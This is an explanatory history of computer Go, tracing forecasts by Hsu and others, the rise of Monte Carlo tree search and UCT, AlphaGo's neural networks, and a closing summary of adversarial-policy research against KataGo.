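Hsu's remedy was to store the result of each local fight with a map of the points on which it depended. As long as no later move touched those points, the program could reuse the result anywhere in the search. On a large board most fights occupy a small area, so most results should stay valid for many moves. Hsu thought it "conceivable" that, with such savings, a full evaluation would need no more than 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, the number needed to decide a single group.

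The hardware then had to make up a factor of up to a million. Hsu reached it in three steps:

- A single chip made with the latest technology could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
- A machine with 480 of these chips would gain at least another factor of 100.
- Ten years of progress in chip-making would bring a further factor of 100.

The machine would search more than 100 trillion positions a second, enough to build a tree as big as Deep Blue's and search up to a million positions to evaluate each end point. Hsu's gut feeling was that, with some optimisation, a trillion positions a second would be enough.

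The weakest step is the use of stored results. In chess, a similar method had made the search tree three or four times smaller, but the bookkeeping had slowed the program by the same factor. Hsu had reasons to expect a better result in Go, but he was still organising a student project to test them. The maps could show when two fights overlapped, but the program would then have to search them together. Strong players could also create overlaps on purpose, as Müller had done in the 29-stone game.

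Hsu also assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players. Fotland had written in 1993 that a strong chess player might read 10 moves ahead, while a strong Go player routinely reads much further. If Fotland was right, a 12-move search would not be enough by itself, and the machine would depend on following selected lines much deeper, as Deep Blue did in chess, for 40 moves or more.

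## How random simulation and AlphaGo overturned the forecasts

In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote Gobble, a program for the 9×9 board whose only Go knowledge beyond the rules was that players should not fill their own eyes. It chose moves using playouts, which are fast, largely random continuations of the game to its end. Programs built on playouts overtook the knowledge-based ones after 2006, and AlphaGo, which combined playouts with neural networks, beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

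### The early evidence

Gobble ran 500 to 1,000 playouts before each move. It valued a point on the board by averaging the results of all the playouts in which Black was the first to play there, whether immediately or much later. The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. Bouzy and Cazenave calculated that, because results may vary by 100 points, an estimate accurate to one point takes about 10,000 playouts.

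Accounts of Gobble's strength conflict. Bouzy and Cazenave's remark that a very simple program beat much more complex ones on the 9×9 board suggests that the knowledge-based approach was already in trouble by 2001, but the details they give are more modest. They report that Gobble played evenly against The Many Faces of Go with a three-stone handicap, which probably went to Gobble, though their wording leaves this open. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, rate Gobble at about 25 kyu. According to Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, it was much weaker than the conventional programs of its time, so few people followed it up for several years.

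Bouzy added playouts to his knowledge-based program Indigo, which won bronze medals on the full-sized board at the Computer Olympiads of 2004 and 2006.

### Why random games can judge a position

Playouts end on a filled board, where the simple count is correct, so a program does not have to judge in advance which groups will live. A group with two one-point eyes survives every playout, because Gobble's one principle is that players never fill their own eyes. A lone stone in an enemy corner dies in most playouts. A group whose fate is uncertain lives in some playouts and dies in others, and the average score reflects both outcomes. Gelly and Silver suggest that random play works because it covers many possible futures, whereas a single predicted line of play is misleading if the prediction is wrong.

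But random players overlook good replies. Suppose a move threatens a large group and only one of the opponent's 100 legal replies saves it. A random opponent plays that reply immediately in only one playout in 100, so the threat looks excellent even if it achieves nothing against a competent player. Running more playouts makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this error.

### Monte Carlo tree search

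The solution was to combine playouts with a growing tree of moves. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, described this method in 2006 and used it in the program Crazy Stone. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
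3. Run a playout from there to the end of the game.
4. Record the win or loss at every position along the path through the tree.

In the example of the threatened group, the search adds the opponent's replies to the tree. The reply that saves the group scores best for the opponent, so the search tries it more and more often, and the estimated value of the threat falls.

The program has to divide its playouts between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A gambler faces the same problem with a row of slot machines whose odds are unknown. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied a solution to that problem to game trees in 2006. Their rule, called UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

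win rate + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, n is the number that continued with this move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

With c = 1 and 100 playouts from a position, a move that has won 36 out of 60 has a rate of 0.60 and a bonus of √(4.605 / 60), or 0.277, for a total of 0.877. A second move has won 22 out of 40, a rate of 0.55, but its bonus is 0.339 and its total is 0.889, so the program tries it next. If that playout is a loss, the second move's total drops to 0.872 and the program returns to the first.

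When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts, not the one with the highest win rate. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go* that, for example, 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts are a safer basis for a choice than 7 wins in 10.

### More computing power, stronger play

With unlimited time and memory, UCT converges on perfect play. In practice, the important question is how much a faster computer helps. Couëtoux and colleagues report how MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, performed against a copy of itself that ran half as many playouts per move.

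| Playouts per move, weaker copy | Wins for the stronger copy, 9×9 | Wins for the stronger copy, 19×19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 90.5% |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 84.5% |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 80.2% |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 58.5% |

Go programmers now had a method that turned faster computers into stronger play, as chess programmers had long had. The gains shrank as the number of playouts rose, but even the last doubling improved play.

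Knowledge helped too, as Wang and Gelly showed in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* by making MoGo's playouts less random. After each move, the program first tried to rescue any of its stones that the move threatened with immediate capture. Otherwise it looked for a hand-written 3×3 pattern next to the last move, then for a capture, and only then played at random. With 70,000 playouts per move on the 9×9 board, these rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41 to 80 percent. Increasing the thinking time of the version without patterns from 20 to 60 seconds raised its win rate only from 42 to 52 percent.

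MoGo also revived Gobble's idea of crediting a move with the results of playouts in which it was played later. These statistics build up quickly but can be misleading, since a move that rescues a group now may be useless ten moves later. MoGo relied on them when it had few direct results for a move and gradually reduced their weight as more came in. In a test with 3,000 playouts per move, they raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 24 percent to between 50 and 60 percent.

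### Fotland changes method

Fotland had watched this progress for a couple of years but thought that MCTS worked only on the 9×9 board. He told Shotwell (2010, *2010 Super Computer Go*) that he changed his mind in 2007, when Crazy Stone won the UEC Cup, which is played on the full-sized board. In early 2008 he rewrote The Many Faces of Go to use UCT. Over half a year he tried more than 400 variations, testing them in matches of 1,000 games, enough to detect a change of a few percentage points in the win rate. The new program won both the 9×9 and the 19×19 events at that year's Computer Olympiad.

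Enzenberger and Müller (2009) wrote in *Fuego* that the new version of The Many Faces of Go was about five stones stronger than the old one, and that computer Go had progressed more in three years than in the previous two decades. Gelly and Silver gave the program's rating on the 9×9 board as about 1800 in 2006 and 2700 in 2010. A player with a 900-point advantage should win more than 99 games out of 100.

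Fotland attributed his Olympiad success partly to the speed of the new method, which let him keep the slow knowledge from his old program and still run over 10,000 playouts a second per processor on the 9×9 board. The playouts used only 17 small patterns, as he explained in *Monte carlo play* (2008), a discussion on the computer Go mailing list. The older knowledge therefore probably guided the choice of moves in the tree.

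### From nine stones to four

No knowledge-based program had won an Ing prize game with nine handicap stones. Programs that used MCTS beat full professionals with nine stones and then with fewer:

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 7 |
| February 2009 | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | MoGo | 6 |
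| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Zen | 5 |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 4 |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 |

The table exaggerates the programs' strength, because Couëtoux and colleagues listed only wins, even when a program lost other games in the same series. Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's developers, told Shotwell in 2010 that nobody had reproduced the program's wins with six and seven stones. Better evidence comes from the online server KGS, where Zen held a steady rank of 6 dan in late 2013. Couëtoux and colleagues put the best programs about four stones below the top professionals.

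These programs still misjudged some fights. In a capturing race, two groups surround each other, and the side that fills the other's liberties first wins. A person counts the liberties, but a program can fill eight of them in 40,320 different orders, and MCTS wastes playouts comparing orders that all lead to the same result. No MCTS program could reliably determine whether such a race was already decided or needed an immediate move. Programs also had trouble when two simple fights were too deep to search together. More computing power did not help much in either case.

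### What AlphaGo added

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program by Google's company DeepMind that combined MCTS with two kinds of neural network. The policy network gives every legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions from KGS and predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time; the best earlier result was 44 percent. A second version then learned to win games, rather than imitate human moves, by playing against earlier copies of itself. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

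In AlphaGo's search, a move's exploration bonus is proportional to its probability divided by one plus the number of times the program has tried it. An untried move with a probability of 40 percent gets 20 times the bonus of an untried move with 2 percent. The program spends little time on unlikely moves, but it can still come back to them if the likely ones turn out badly.

The value network is a learned evaluation function that estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but this failed. Successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the stronger policy network played against itself. It was then almost as accurate as averaging playouts by that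 policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. A version without playouts was stronger than every earlier program, which showed that a program could evaluate Go positions well without playing them out. The version that used both methods won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one.

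On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. With a four-stone handicap in its opponents' favor, it won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen. In October 2015 a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*.

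### How the forecasts turned out

In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues expected only that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best people. They noted that progress had slowed in the past few years, and the smallest handicap at which a program had beaten a top professional had indeed stayed at four stones since March 2012. But programs had gone from nine stones to four in under four years, and at that average rate they would have reached even games around the start of 2015. The longer trend predicted later progress better than the recent slowdown did, although programs needed a new method to continue it.

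Silver and Hassabis announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016 and wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years. A Go player quoted in Scientific American had expected Fan Hui to win, and was struck that AlphaGo did not suddenly start playing senseless moves after a run of sensible ones, as much other software did.

Even then, some Go programmers doubted that AlphaGo could beat Lee. After Huang (2016) announced the result on the computer Go mailing list, Fotland ranked it with the invention of MCTS. But another contributor would have bet on Lee if Lee studied the weaknesses of programs, arguing that AlphaGo's good intuition made up for the faults of MCTS without removing them, and that the program might collapse in a long capturing race. Lee first predicted that he would win 5–0, then 4–1 after learning how AlphaGo worked, according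 to the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues*.

| Forecast | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | world-champion level in about 2035 | 19 years early |
| Hut, 1997 | a hundred years or more | 19 years |
| Hsu, 2007 | within ten years, by chess-style search | about nine years, by another method |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014 | eventually | 20 months |
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | 5–0, later 4–1, to Lee | 4–1 to AlphaGo |

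In a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut said, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction". Levy also admitted his mistake in HuffPost UK, and said he had not allowed for DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, taking up the problem. The policy network got around the obstacle Levy had named by learning from experts' moves, without needing explanations.

Myers's forecast of a date in the 22nd century is harder to call wrong, because it was for a computer that could play Go with a chess-like approach, which AlphaGo did not use. The mistake was to treat his date as a forecast for computer Go in general.

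Hsu predicted the date correctly but not the method. His proposed machine would have searched about 500,000 times as many positions a second as Deep Blue. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but it selected and evaluated them better. AlphaGo's success does not prove that Hsu's design would have failed.

### Was coded knowledge a dead end?

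In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Go was one of his examples. He considered the long effort to avoid search by using human knowledge irrelevant, or worse, once programmers applied search effectively on a large scale.

Fotland's rewrite supports Sutton, because changing the search method gained five stones in months after the old design had made little progress in years. But coded knowledge remained useful inside the new programs. MoGo's patterns nearly doubled its wins against GNU Go, and Zen's author put a lot of hand-written knowledge into its playouts. Couëtoux and colleagues wrote that early MCTS programs had needed no expertise in Go, but that by 2013 competitive ones did. They still called encoding human expertise the main bottleneck.

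AlphaGo used some coded knowledge but needed much less of it. Its fast playouts relied on small pattern features. The policy network's accuracy was 55.7 percent with only the board and recent moves as input, and adding features calculated from the position raised it to 57.0 percent. AlphaGo depended far more on human games, which contain knowledge that nobody had to write down as rules.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, had the rules and the symmetries of the board built in, but it started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It used no playouts, and it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Sutton's claim that coded knowledge proved "irrelevant" therefore holds for the eventual outcome, but it is too strong for the decade before, when such knowledge made MCTS programs considerably better.

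Programs that learned to judge groups still misjudged some of them. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a leading program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human player, although amateurs could beat the new program. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a living group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including training on such positions, and found new attacks that beat each of them.
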